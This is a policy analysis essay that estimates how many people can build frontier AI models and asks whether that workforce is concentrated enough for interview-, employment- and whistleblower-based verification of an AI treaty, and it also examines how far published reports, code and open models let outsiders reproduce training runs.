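# Is frontier AI expertise concentrated enough for people-based treaty verification?

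## What people-based verification needs from the workforce

People-based verification checks compliance with an international agreement through the people who would do the forbidden work. For artificial intelligence (AI), inspectors and intelligence services would interview researchers, track where they work, protect those who report violations and recruit informants. Governments have used such methods in nuclear and chemical arms control, and several research groups now propose them for agreements that would limit or halt development of the most capable AI systems, usually alongside checks on computer chips and data centres. People-based methods need little new technology, so states could start using them quickly. How much they would reveal depends on how many people in the world can build a leading AI model and how many a secret project would have to employ.

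Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to stop AI development short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty's verification. Inspectors can check compliance with the cap largely by counting and monitoring chips. The research ban is harder to check this way because a better training method may begin as a few pages of notes and some small experiments. Article IX therefore deals with the researchers themselves.

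At home, each government would have an agency know the researchers who work close to the banned topics, tell them which research is banned, and punish those who break the rules. Abroad, the United States and China would interview people who used to work on those topics or now work near them, and the researcher's own government could observe the interviews to watch for misconduct. They would also monitor these people's employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. *Article IX*, a variant on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence, would have the verifiers monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

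Resident auditors have a good precedent in arms control. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes the thirty American inspectors who lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. An auditor in an AI company would have a harder task, because a banned algorithm looks much like any other code and has no identifying feature as simple as a missile's length. An auditor also sees only the organisation where they are stationed. A covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides from the others, would more likely be somewhere else, so the other methods would have to find it.

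### How people would produce evidence

In interviews, inspectors look for contradictions by asking many people a narrow set of agreed questions and comparing their answers with one another and with the government's declarations. Staff can agree on a false story, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suspect that they may struggle to tell it convincingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview a facility's personnel. For AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose holding the interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and they think states could have this running within a year. It is difficult to know whom to interview, because a government that breaks the treaty will try to keep the people who have seen the violation away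 from inspectors. Even if one of them does appear, inspectors have no dependable way to detect a practised liar. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, includes polygraphs among 28 possible mechanisms but concedes that research has not shown them to be reliable for screening.

Employment tracking starts from a list of names. The verifier records where each person works and looks for suspicious changes, such as a specialist leaving a well-known laboratory for an unknown employer and ceasing to publish, or several people with complementary skills doing so within a few months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a less formal version, in which intelligence agencies watch a rival's AI researchers for changes in behaviour that would suggest a secret project. A job change proves nothing alone, since people also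 retire, fall ill and found companies, but it can help the verifier decide where to look next. The verifier needs good leads because the Scher draft allows at most twenty challenge inspections a year on one country's territory, and the United States and China must both agree to each. Employment records would also be harder to interpret at the start of the treaty, because a halt to frontier research would put a large part of the profession out of work at once. Researchers with decent civilian salaries are less open to recruitment and easier to track. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

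Whistleblowers volunteer information that inspectors would otherwise have to obtain through interviews. The draft's Article X would void confidentiality agreements that prevent such reporting, forbid retaliation, open anonymous channels and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Money might help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which Scher takes as a model, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a person who lives under state surveillance cannot safely send an email. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected country should periodically send all its relevant employees to an office that the verifier secures, for visits of equal length, so that those who report something do not stand out. While there, employees could compare their employer's declarations with what they know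 of the work. They could then expose a violation without knowing that one has taken place, for example by reporting that the declared training code differs from the code they work with.

Governments can gather human intelligence without the other side's consent. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, defines espionage as case officers collecting secret information from foreign agents. Officers would approach people inside or close to a suspected AI project, and other services would search financial records for unexplained hiring or chip rentals. An agent can report on an undeclared project, but a government that wants to convince others may be unable to say how it knows without exposing the source. Scher also thinks that AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs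 with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips.

### Few enough to watch, many enough to talk

Two groups of people matter for people-based verification. The expert pool is everyone in the world who could do a given part of frontier AI development, so a verifier would have to watch all of them. The project staff are the people working on one particular project, any of whom could reveal it. Verification works best if the pool is small enough to list and the staff of any covert project is large enough that somebody is likely to talk, leak or make a mistake.

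Scher and colleagues base their hopes for Article IX on the first condition, arguing that relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Baker and colleagues rely on the second, arguing that large groups find it hard to collude without disclosures or leaks. But the same facts can help meet one condition while making the other harder to meet.

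Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people in the world can do the forbidden work and that a project needs ten of them. A verifier could interview all 500 in a year at two per working day, and people would notice if ten members of so small a community disappeared. But only ten specialists could reveal the secret, and a government would choose the ten it trusted most. Now suppose that 500,000 people can do the work and a project needs a thousand. No agency could interview them all or follow their careers, but any of the thousand workers could reveal the secret. Rare skills tend to reduce both the number of people who can do the work and the number a project needs. If success depends on a few exceptional researchers, the verifier has fewer people to monitor, but the project also has fewer people who could expose it.

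Hardware security, a narrow specialism, already looks like the first of these cases. A state would probably need experts in it to defeat monitoring devices attached to AI chips. An academic in the field told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students, and that the handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware all know each other. A verifier might well identify most of these researchers and give each a chance to report. It is less clear that this would be enough, because a violator might need only a few of them.

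The methods depend on the two conditions to different degrees. Employment tracking is almost useless without a list, and routine interviews are not much better. Whistleblowing can work without a list, provided enough people know something and can reach a safe channel. Human intelligence benefits from both conditions, since an officer needs to know whom to approach and that person must be willing to talk.

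The conflict is less severe because many of a project's staff need not belong to the expert pool. Among the people who would know about an undeclared data centre, Baker and colleagues count construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, procurement and finance clerks, and the officials who gave the order. Their skills are too common for a verifier to list them in advance, but each is a possible witness. Their value as witnesses depends on what they can recognise. A technician who installs racks of AI chips in an unmarked building has seen something suspicious, but one who maintains the machines in a declared data centre may be unable to tell a permitted computing job from a forbidden one. Compartmentalisation makes violations harder still to recognise. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues regard a state's freedom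 to hide work from some employees, select others for loyalty and threaten the rest as the main weakness of any whistleblower scheme.

### The stages of a frontier training run

The number of specialists a project needs, and the number of other people who would notice it, vary a good deal between the stages of making a model. A frontier training run is the training of a model about as capable as the best in existence at the time. Its size is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The Scher draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It measures hardware speed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.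 Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about four years. A banned run therefore needs either a large installation, with people to build and operate it, or years of computing time.

Engineers begin by gathering text, code and images on a huge scale, removing duplicates and low-quality material, and often using existing models to write more. Much of this is ordinary large-scale software engineering that a great many people can do, but far fewer have the experience to decide which mixture of sources will improve the final model.

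At the same time, researchers choose the model's architecture, which is the layout of the neural network, and the procedure that will adjust its parameters, the numbers set during training. They train small models and extrapolate to large ones, which takes mathematical skill and good judgement about which experiments to pursue. This stage leaves the faintest human trail, meaning the evidence that a project leaves through its staff, such as hiring, travel and talk. It can also need very little computing power. Scher cites a finding that developers produced about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. But he also reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. To find out which ones work at scale, a team needs larger experiments,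 which require more chips and usually more people.

Pretraining is the long run in which the model first learns general patterns from the data. It involves more people outside research than any other stage. Specialists in distributed computing split the calculation across thousands of chips and keep those chips supplied with data. Others write low-level code for the hardware, and engineers stay on call to deal with the constant failures in a cluster that size. Operators run the data centre and its power and cooling.

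After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. They train it further on examples of good behaviour and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers. The scarce skill is designing tasks and rewards that improve the model without teaching it to cheat. Developers also hire outside experts and graders, sometimes in large numbers, to write problems and judge answers.

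Evaluation takes place throughout the process and is also its last step. Test designers, security specialists and experts in fields such as biology measure what the model can do. There may be few of them, but they would be unusually valuable witnesses for a verifier because they learn how capable the model has become, which most of the people who built the cluster never do.

Written instructions cover only part of this work. An engineer who has worked on several large runs may recognise which disturbances in the training curve will pass and which need a restart, but may have trouble explaining how. Such skill is usually called tacit knowledge, and people gain it by doing the work and by working beside others who can do it. Where a stage depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the pool of people who can do it will stay small even if every research paper is public.

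A project can also start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are published. It then needs no pretraining team, so it requires fewer people and fewer skills. The Scher draft addresses this by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general cap.

### Reproducing, matching and advancing

The size of the expert pool also depends on what the project is trying to achieve, and here estimates easily go astray.

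Reproducing a known capability means building a model as good as an existing one, perhaps one a few years old. The team knows the goal is reachable and can often consult published methods or compare its results with an open-weight model. Matching the frontier means equalling the best current model, whose developers may have kept the decisive details secret and trained it on far more hardware than most organisations own. Advancing the frontier means producing a capability that no model yet has, which requires unpublished ideas and the means to test them at scale. Fewer people can do the work at each level. An engineer who could rebuild a two-year-old model from its technical report may be unable to match or advance the frontier.

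A treaty can forbid any of the three, and the Scher draft in effect forbids more than one. Its research ban is aimed chiefly at advances, which fits the small community that Scher and colleagues have in mind for Article IX. The cap on training also covers runs far below the frontier. Scher and colleagues put training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both open-weight models from 2025. A secret run on either scale would exceed the cap several times over. More people could carry out such a run than could improve on today's best models, so the number of elite researchers is a poor guide to how well a verifier could police the cap through people.

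The three aims also become more alike if a halt succeeds. Once the frontier stops moving, matching the best model means reproducing an old one, and each new class of engineers may add to the number who can do it. But Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That would leave many fewer willing recruits, but those who left the field would still know how to do the work, and a government running a covert project could exempt its staff from the penalties.

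Both conditions may fail for a project that seeks an entirely different approach to machine intelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a search for a new approach might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Such a group would have few members who could reveal it, and a verifier who did not know what the new approach was could hardly list the people capable of finding it.

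## Counts of the people who can build frontier models

Published estimates of the expert pool run from fewer than 150 people to tens of millions. All are rough, and they differ mainly because they cover different groups of people. The lowest come from executives who hire AI researchers and have guessed how many could lead a frontier training run. The highest come from Scher and colleagues, who looked at user numbers for a model-sharing website and enrolments in an online course.

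### From 150 people to a thousand

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, an early research leader at OpenAI who later headed Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence. In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, Heath (2025) asked him how many people in the world knew what they were doing. Luan said there were "probably sub 150" people he would trust with a giant compute budget to plan and carry out the entire training of a frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of those 150, and that the total was probably under a thousand.

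Luan was counting people who could lead the work and those who would help them most. Funders won't commit that much money to someone without a record, which requires having already helped to run a large training effort. Few organisations can afford such an effort, and Luan thinks each has room for only a few people. In ordinary software, he explained, one engineer can write the save function while another works on cloud storage, but people training a model all change the same parameters, so their decisions interfere with one another. He would rather have ten of the best researchers than a hundred average ones, and he expects the best-funded projects to keep their teams small even as the field grows. Some of the scarcity he describes is therefore a shortage of positions, and many people who could learn the job may never have had the chance.

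Luan more or less agrees, and told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. Newcomers from physics, quantitative finance or undergraduate research become useful very quickly if they work beside a couple of people who remember what went wrong in earlier runs. This is a problem for a verifier, because a complete list of the 150 would start to go out of date within a few years, and a government that had recruited a few veterans could use them to train others. Experience also loses some of its value whenever the training recipe changes, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Luan thinks established laboratories then have to discard much of what they had perfected, which gives new teams an opening. A halt would presumably slow the supply of newcomers, since the laboratories where they now learn would stop doing the work.

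Naveen Rao gave a similar number when he was head of generative AI at the data company Databricks. According to a news article that OODA Loop excerpted, Databricks easily found software engineers but had much more trouble finding people who had trained a large language model from scratch or could help with hard problems such as hallucination, a model's tendency to invent facts. Rao thought there might be only a couple of hundred such people. His two qualifications are quite different, and the first is a matter of past experience, which more people gain every time a new team trains a model. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (December 2024), he compared the search for top researchers to looking for the basketball player LeBron James. But in the part of the interview that Socra's *The AI talents wars are just getting started* reposts, he says that more people are taking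 jobs building and managing the computing infrastructure.

In 2024 Databricks said it had spent $10 million on the training run for its model DBRX. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, corrected this in Newcomer's *DATABRICKS CEO ALI GHODSI*, saying the company had spent about $20 million on the computing cluster, and only $4 million of that on the run that produced the model. The other $16 million or so went on downtime, false starts and beginners' mistakes. A more experienced team might have saved most of that money, but Databricks still got its model. A government could choose to accept similar losses, so a shortage of experienced people may make a covert project slower and more expensive without preventing it.

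Journalists often give a rounder figure of fewer than 1,000 people, but they have used it for two different abilities. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) cited several industry insiders for the number of scientists qualified to build the most advanced language models of the day. By December, Fortune (2025) was giving the same figure for researchers who could advance the frontier on their own, which is considerably harder. ARPU gives a range from a few hundred to the low thousands. These figures agree fairly well, but the insiders work in one small industry and may be repeating one another. They also compete for star researchers, so they have more reason to think about who could lead a project than about who could do useful work on one.

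### How Scher and colleagues reached 5,000

Scher and colleagues tried to count the technical staff of the top AI companies by adding up the names on the published contributor or author lists for six models. They give the calculation in a note to the treaty draft.

| Model | Developer | Year | People listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 2024 | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 559 |
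| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 |
| **Total** | | | **2,708** |

Anthropic and xAI do not disclose enough for such a count, and other companies may also have capable staff. To allow for them, Scher and colleagues raised the total to about 5,000. The 2,292 people they added make up 46 per cent of that total and are not drawn from any list.

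The lists come from different years, so a researcher who moved from Meta to OpenAI after Llama 3 could appear twice, but such duplicates probably add little to the total of 2,708. ARPU, citing the investment firm SignalFire, reports that rivals hired away 5.4 per cent of Google's AI staff and 4.3 per cent of Meta's in 2024. If the people on the Gemini and Llama lists moved at those rates, about 85 of them would have changed companies in a year, and only some would have ended up on one of the other lists. Even at three times those rates, duplicates would make up less than a tenth of the total.

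A bigger problem is that each company decides for itself whom to credit. Google's list accounts for 42 per cent of the total and is nearly six times as long as DeepSeek's. Google is much larger, but a company that gives credit generously may also name people who helped for only a few days or managed a neighbouring team. If all 650 people in Luan's two groups worked at these six companies, they would make up only 24 per cent of the names. The rest may be good engineers and researchers, but by his standard the projects do not depend on them.

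Contributor lists also omit some staff. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that OpenAI had 770 employees in 2023, two years before it named 470 contributors to GPT-5. Many of the unlisted employees sold products or handled legal and financial affairs. But a list may also leave out people who were working on a different model at the time and engineers who keep the clusters running. An engineer who knows how to keep thousands of chips working together for months would be useful to a covert project whether or not a technical report mentions them.

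Former staff are harder to count. The Blaze's *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?*, an opinion piece, notes that 11 of the 14 people who wrote Meta's original LLaMA paper had left the company by 2025. Some of them founded Mistral AI in Paris. That turnover is much higher than the 4.3 per cent of its AI staff that Meta lost to rivals each year, partly because the LLaMA figure covers a longer period and every kind of departure. It also suggests that the best-known people move most. If so, the employers listed for the people a verifier most needs to identify will go out of date first. People who leave still know how to train a model, so they belong in the expert pool. A count of it has to include people who left before the latest model came out, as well as those who have retired or changed fields, but the six lists include them only by chance.

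The 2,708 names include people with minor roles and leave out people with important ones, and nobody can tell from the lists alone which group is larger. The estimate of 5,000 is reasonable for the number of people who worked on leading models at the top companies in 2024 and 2025, but it is probably too high for people who could direct such work and too low for everyone who could contribute to it.

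### The same count in late 2026

The companies have grown a great deal since then. According to Pasricha, Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives later headcounts from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

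The 5,300 covers all of Anthropic's employees, including sales staff and lawyers, so it is an upper limit on the company's technical staff. Even so, it suggests that the 2,292 people Scher and colleagues allowed for companies without lists may now be too low. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's entire workforce was only about two-fifths of that number. Today its technical staff alone would match it if about 43 per cent of employees did technical work. If half do, Anthropic and the six old lists together come to about 5,400 people, not counting xAI, Amazon, the newer start-ups or the people whom the other six companies have hired since their lists appeared. The technical staff of the top companies therefore probably number well over 5,000 by now, and could easily be twice that.

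The number of experts is unlikely to have grown as fast as headcount. Anthropic cannot have hired 4,000 people who had already led frontier training runs, because there were never that many. Most of its recruits must have come from ordinary software engineering, universities or jobs outside research, though some will have become experts since they arrived. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 1,070 employees between them in 2023, and their technical staff from that time have now had roughly the three or four years that Luan thinks a beginner needs. If he is right, his 2025 figure of 150 is already out of date, and the much larger intake of 2025 and 2026 will have that much experience towards the end of the decade.

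### Conferences, chip makers and course enrolments

Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. This figure includes company researchers as well as academics and students, whom a count based on companies would miss. Conference organisers also keep names and affiliations, which would be useful to a verifier. But the figure is a poor measure of skill, because many attendees work on subjects like medical imaging or the theory of learning and have never trained a large model, while many capable engineers never go to a conference. Someone who attends two conferences in a year may also be counted twice.

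Scher and colleagues next estimate that about a million people work for companies that make AI chips or the equipment and memory those chips need. They added up headcounts from 2023 to 2025 for ten firms and got 896,000, leaving out Google's chip division because they had no number for it. More than half of these people work for Samsung (263,000) and Huawei (208,000), which also make phones and many other products. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has 36,000 employees. Scher and colleagues say that core technical staff are probably a small part of the total, and that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand.

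Making chips is a different skill from training models. A process engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, could not train a frontier model, and a covert project that already had chips would not need such an engineer. The number of chip experts becomes relevant if a treaty also bans research into better chips, as the Scher draft does. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might then do better to monitor companies rather than individuals, since a small breakaway group could hardly build a chip factory.

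The widest estimate covers people with at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues put their number in the millions or tens of millions. They cite the 8 million users that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, had in April 2025, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. For comparison, they note that the world has 47 million professional software developers. Having an account or taking the course shows interest and perhaps some competence, and many people will have done both. The estimate is useful as a measure of how many people could start to learn, but a list of them would be too long for a verifier to do much with.

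### How often people change laboratories

A list of experts is only useful for tracking employment if the verifier can keep it current. As a rough estimate from the SignalFire rates, between 215 and 270 of 5,000 people would move to a rival each year. That is about one every working day, which is manageable. With 50,000 people it would be about ten a day, not counting those who left the industry.

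Well-known researchers seem to move more often than that. In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). By August, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), Lilian Weng had become the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and she too was reportedly returning to OpenAI. In July, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meta spent heavily to attract leading researchers, but several soon left, some for OpenAI. These examples come from news coverage of prominent researchers, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole profession.

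Axios describes the leading companies as one closely connected system that keeps hiring from the same small pool. This could help a verifier, because people who have worked in two or three of the same laboratories know one another's abilities and would probably notice if a former colleague disappeared from public view. They may also disclose confidential information. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple has sued, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information out of job candidates. Whatever the court decides, job interviews are evidently one way for a rival to learn about secret work. Movement between companies also spreads tacit knowledge, so over time more people can do what only a single laboratory once could.

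New companies form quickly around a few senior people. The forecasting company FutureSearch counted the senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that it could identify at several young laboratories. It found two at Safe Superintelligence (both co-founders), five to nine at Thinking Machines, four or five at Ineffable Intelligence, and four at Discovery Loop (its four founders, all from Google). At Reflection AI, which has about 320 employees, it could confirm only a small core of such researchers. FutureSearch defined seniority strictly and relied on what people say publicly about their careers, so the true numbers may be higher. The counts fit Luan's view that a few veterans can make a larger group of less experienced people productive, although founding a laboratory does not mean reaching the frontier.

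Experts who leave a job don't always start a new one right away. FutureSearch expects non-compete agreements and garden leave, in which a departing employee is paid to stay away from work, to delay some moves by six to twelve months. During that time, a specialist may look much like someone who has joined a covert project. The verifier could ask the former employer for the contract, and a treaty might require employers to hand it over. Without such a rule, a gap of several months in an expert's record would be very weak evidence of covert work.

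### Which count fits which project

Scher goes through the same range of estimates and, like the treaty draft, settles on thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. He calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure but gives no separate calculation for it. There are fairly clear reasons for choosing a figure between the 5,000 company staff and the 70,000 conference attendees. The skills needed to advance the frontier are rare, which excludes nearly all the software engineers. But a watch list limited to current employees of a few companies would leave out former staff, academics and people at smaller firms, any of whom might be recruited. Scher adds the condition that humans rather than AI systems must still be doing most of the research.

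His figure is best understood as the number of people worth watching. Far fewer could lead work that advances the frontier, and the closest estimate available is Luan's 150, or 650 with his second group included. A verifier could realistically interview them all. Interviewing only them would be a mistake, because nobody knows in advance which of the less experienced researchers will have the next important idea. A government might also avoid using famous researchers precisely because others would notice their absence.

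The technical staff of the leading companies are a better guide to who could match the best current model. They know methods that their employers have not published, and together they cover every stage of the work, although most know only one or two stages well. There were perhaps 5,000 of them in 2025 and there are probably closer to 10,000 now, plus an unknown number of former employees. A covert project would need a suitable combination of these people, so the total is a poor measure of how many different teams a government could assemble.

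The pool of experts who could reproduce an older model is even larger, and its size is much less certain. Rao's estimate that a couple of hundred people had trained a language model from scratch is the only narrow estimate that comes close to describing this pool, and far more people have done so now. The figure of 70,000 conference attendees is roughly the right size, but it includes many people who could not do the work and leaves out many who could. The actual number depends on how old the model is and how much its developers have published.

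## What published reports, code and models let outsiders reproduce

AI developers publish their models at three levels of openness. Some release only the weights, or trained parameters. Others add a technical report on the design and the training procedure. A few also release the data, the code, intermediate versions of the model and the training logs, so that another team could in principle repeat the whole training run. With a fuller release, a new team needs to learn less from people who have done the work before.

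### Three levels of openness

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked 41 model releases against 24 requirements for documenting pretraining, such as saying where the data came from and how much computing the run used. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, while the 14 full releases met 16.1. The best-documented open-weight release scored 10, and the worst-documented full release scored 14. Full releases were bound to do better because publishing data and code counts towards the score.

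Ministral 3, a family of small models from the French company Mistral, scored 3 and is close to a weights-only release. Islam and Zaman normally included a model only if its developers had written a technical report, so a true weights-only release would probably score even lower. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, all from 2025, came with more detailed reports, as did Trinity Large, which the start-up Arcee AI released in 2026. The audit somewhat understates what an engineer can learn from such reports, because 15 of its 24 requirements concern data and none concerns network architecture, which these companies describe fairly well.

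The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) went much further with *Olmo 3* (2025), and so did Marin, an open laboratory that records its experiments in public. Full releases have continued in 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), data mixtures and code for every stage of a model trained on AMD chips. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, includes a list of every dataset used, with exact versions and licences.

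Some full releases now exceed the limits in the Scher draft. The bigger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so its pretraining used roughly 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the draft's cap of 10²⁴. Ai2 ran 512 GPUs, the processors that do the training, for nine and a half days and then 1,024 for another 35, for a total of nearly a million GPU-hours. Anyone can download the recipe, so getting the hardware would probably be the harder part of repeating the run.

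### What an outsider can find for each stage

Training data are difficult to copy from a technical report. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 disclosed how much data the developer used, but only two gave an adequate breakdown by language and none gave one by subject. An outsider can use public collections instead. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes at length how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. For English web text, the company relied mainly on two public collections totalling 5.1 trillion tokens. The first stage of training used 75 per cent English web text, 12 per cent text in other languages, 10 per cent code and 3 per cent mathematics. Earlier research had recommended 25 per cent code, but the playbook reports that this much code made the model worse at English in Hugging Face's own tests, so the team cut the share to 10 per cent.

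A published report often gives enough detail to reproduce a model's architecture and training settings. Hugging Face was able to tabulate the learning rates and batch sizes used for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the batch size is the amount of text used for each update. Leading developers also borrow from one another. Moonshot AI started from DeepSeek-V3's architecture when it designed Kimi K2, and Alibaba started from Meta's Llama for its first Qwen models.

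Software for large training runs is also public, though none of the 27 open-weight releases included training code that met the audit's criteria. Moonshot used Megatron-LM, an open codebase for splitting one model across many GPUs. Its core has 93,000 lines of code, and Hugging Face warns that beginners will find it hard to use. TorchTitan, a newer alternative with fewer features, has about 7,000 lines. Thinking Machines Lab adapted TorchTitan, though it could presumably have afforded to write its own software.

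A full release also lets outsiders resume training partway through. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from a download of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, as it stood after 1,907,359 training steps, and ran the next stage following Ai2's published settings for 50 billion tokens. The download included the optimiser state, the running record that the training software keeps for each parameter. Most open-weight releases lack this record, so outsiders can train those models further but cannot resume the original run exactly.

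Post-training material is plentiful for mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and much scarcer in other areas. Evaluation is probably the most open stage, because most standard tests are public. But these tests miss some problems. Hugging Face staff discovered while chatting with unfinished versions of SmolLM3 that their software had deleted all system messages (the standing instructions a model receives) from the training data.

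### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

The most thorough test of what outsiders can do with a technical report followed the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and described how it had trained R1 from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It set the model problems, scored the answers with simple rules and used the scores for reinforcement learning with an algorithm called GRPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek withheld the training data, the detailed settings and the 800,000 examples it had used to teach smaller models to reason.

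Outsiders reproduced those smaller models quickly. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Other groups could do the same because they could run R1 themselves. They collected problems, had R1 solve them, discarded wrong answers and trained a public Qwen model on the rest. The table gives results for models with 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition.

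| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| Light-R1 | about 76,000 | 73.0 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| S1k-1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so the top three are effectively tied. All the projects except AM had a small advantage over DeepSeek, because they started from a version of Qwen that already followed instructions. Even so, two groups matched DeepSeek without its data, and two others came within 16 points of it with about a thousand examples.

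Hugging Face's *Open R1* aimed to rebuild the whole process behind DeepSeek's R1 in three steps: copy the distilled models, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero (a version of R1 trained without worked examples), and go all the way from a base model to a finished one. The project completed the first step in May 2025, about four months after R1 appeared, using training commands written for a single machine with eight H100s. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, against 51.3 for DeepSeek's equivalent, but 4.5 points lower than DeepSeek's on another mathematics test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems beat R1 on tasks from an international olympiad. The project has not announced completion of the other two steps.

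The reinforcement learning took more work because there were no R1 outputs to copy. Zhang and colleagues list 15 replications, including ones from ByteDance and Xiaomi. These teams had to assemble their own problems, and much of that work was choosing which ones to keep. StepFun removed multiple-choice questions and proofs, which software cannot score reliably. Skywork, another company, discarded programming problems without a full set of tests and rated the difficulty of the rest by how often existing models solved them. Several groups changed the learning algorithm, so DeepSeek's exact choice does not seem to have been essential.

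All 15 started from models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek started from one with 671 billion. At least for small models, the results are weaker than those from distillation. One 7-billion-parameter replication scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), compared with the 55.5 per cent that DeepSeek reported for its distilled model of that size. The outsiders clearly understood the method, but none showed that they could repeat the work at DeepSeek's scale. They had little reason to try, since anyone who wanted R1 could download it. A covert project could also download it and use distillation to avoid some of the harder research.

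### Small teams and AI agents

In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, Siri carried out SmolLM3's entire post-training recipe alone, within weeks, on one machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Siri started with a base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 2 to 72 per cent. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 13 to 57 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for Meta's own post-trained version. One stage needed more memory than the machine had, so Siri dropped the long examples, and scores on difficult science questions fell for a time. The model was tiny and others had already debugged the recipe, but post-training was specialist work only a few years ago.

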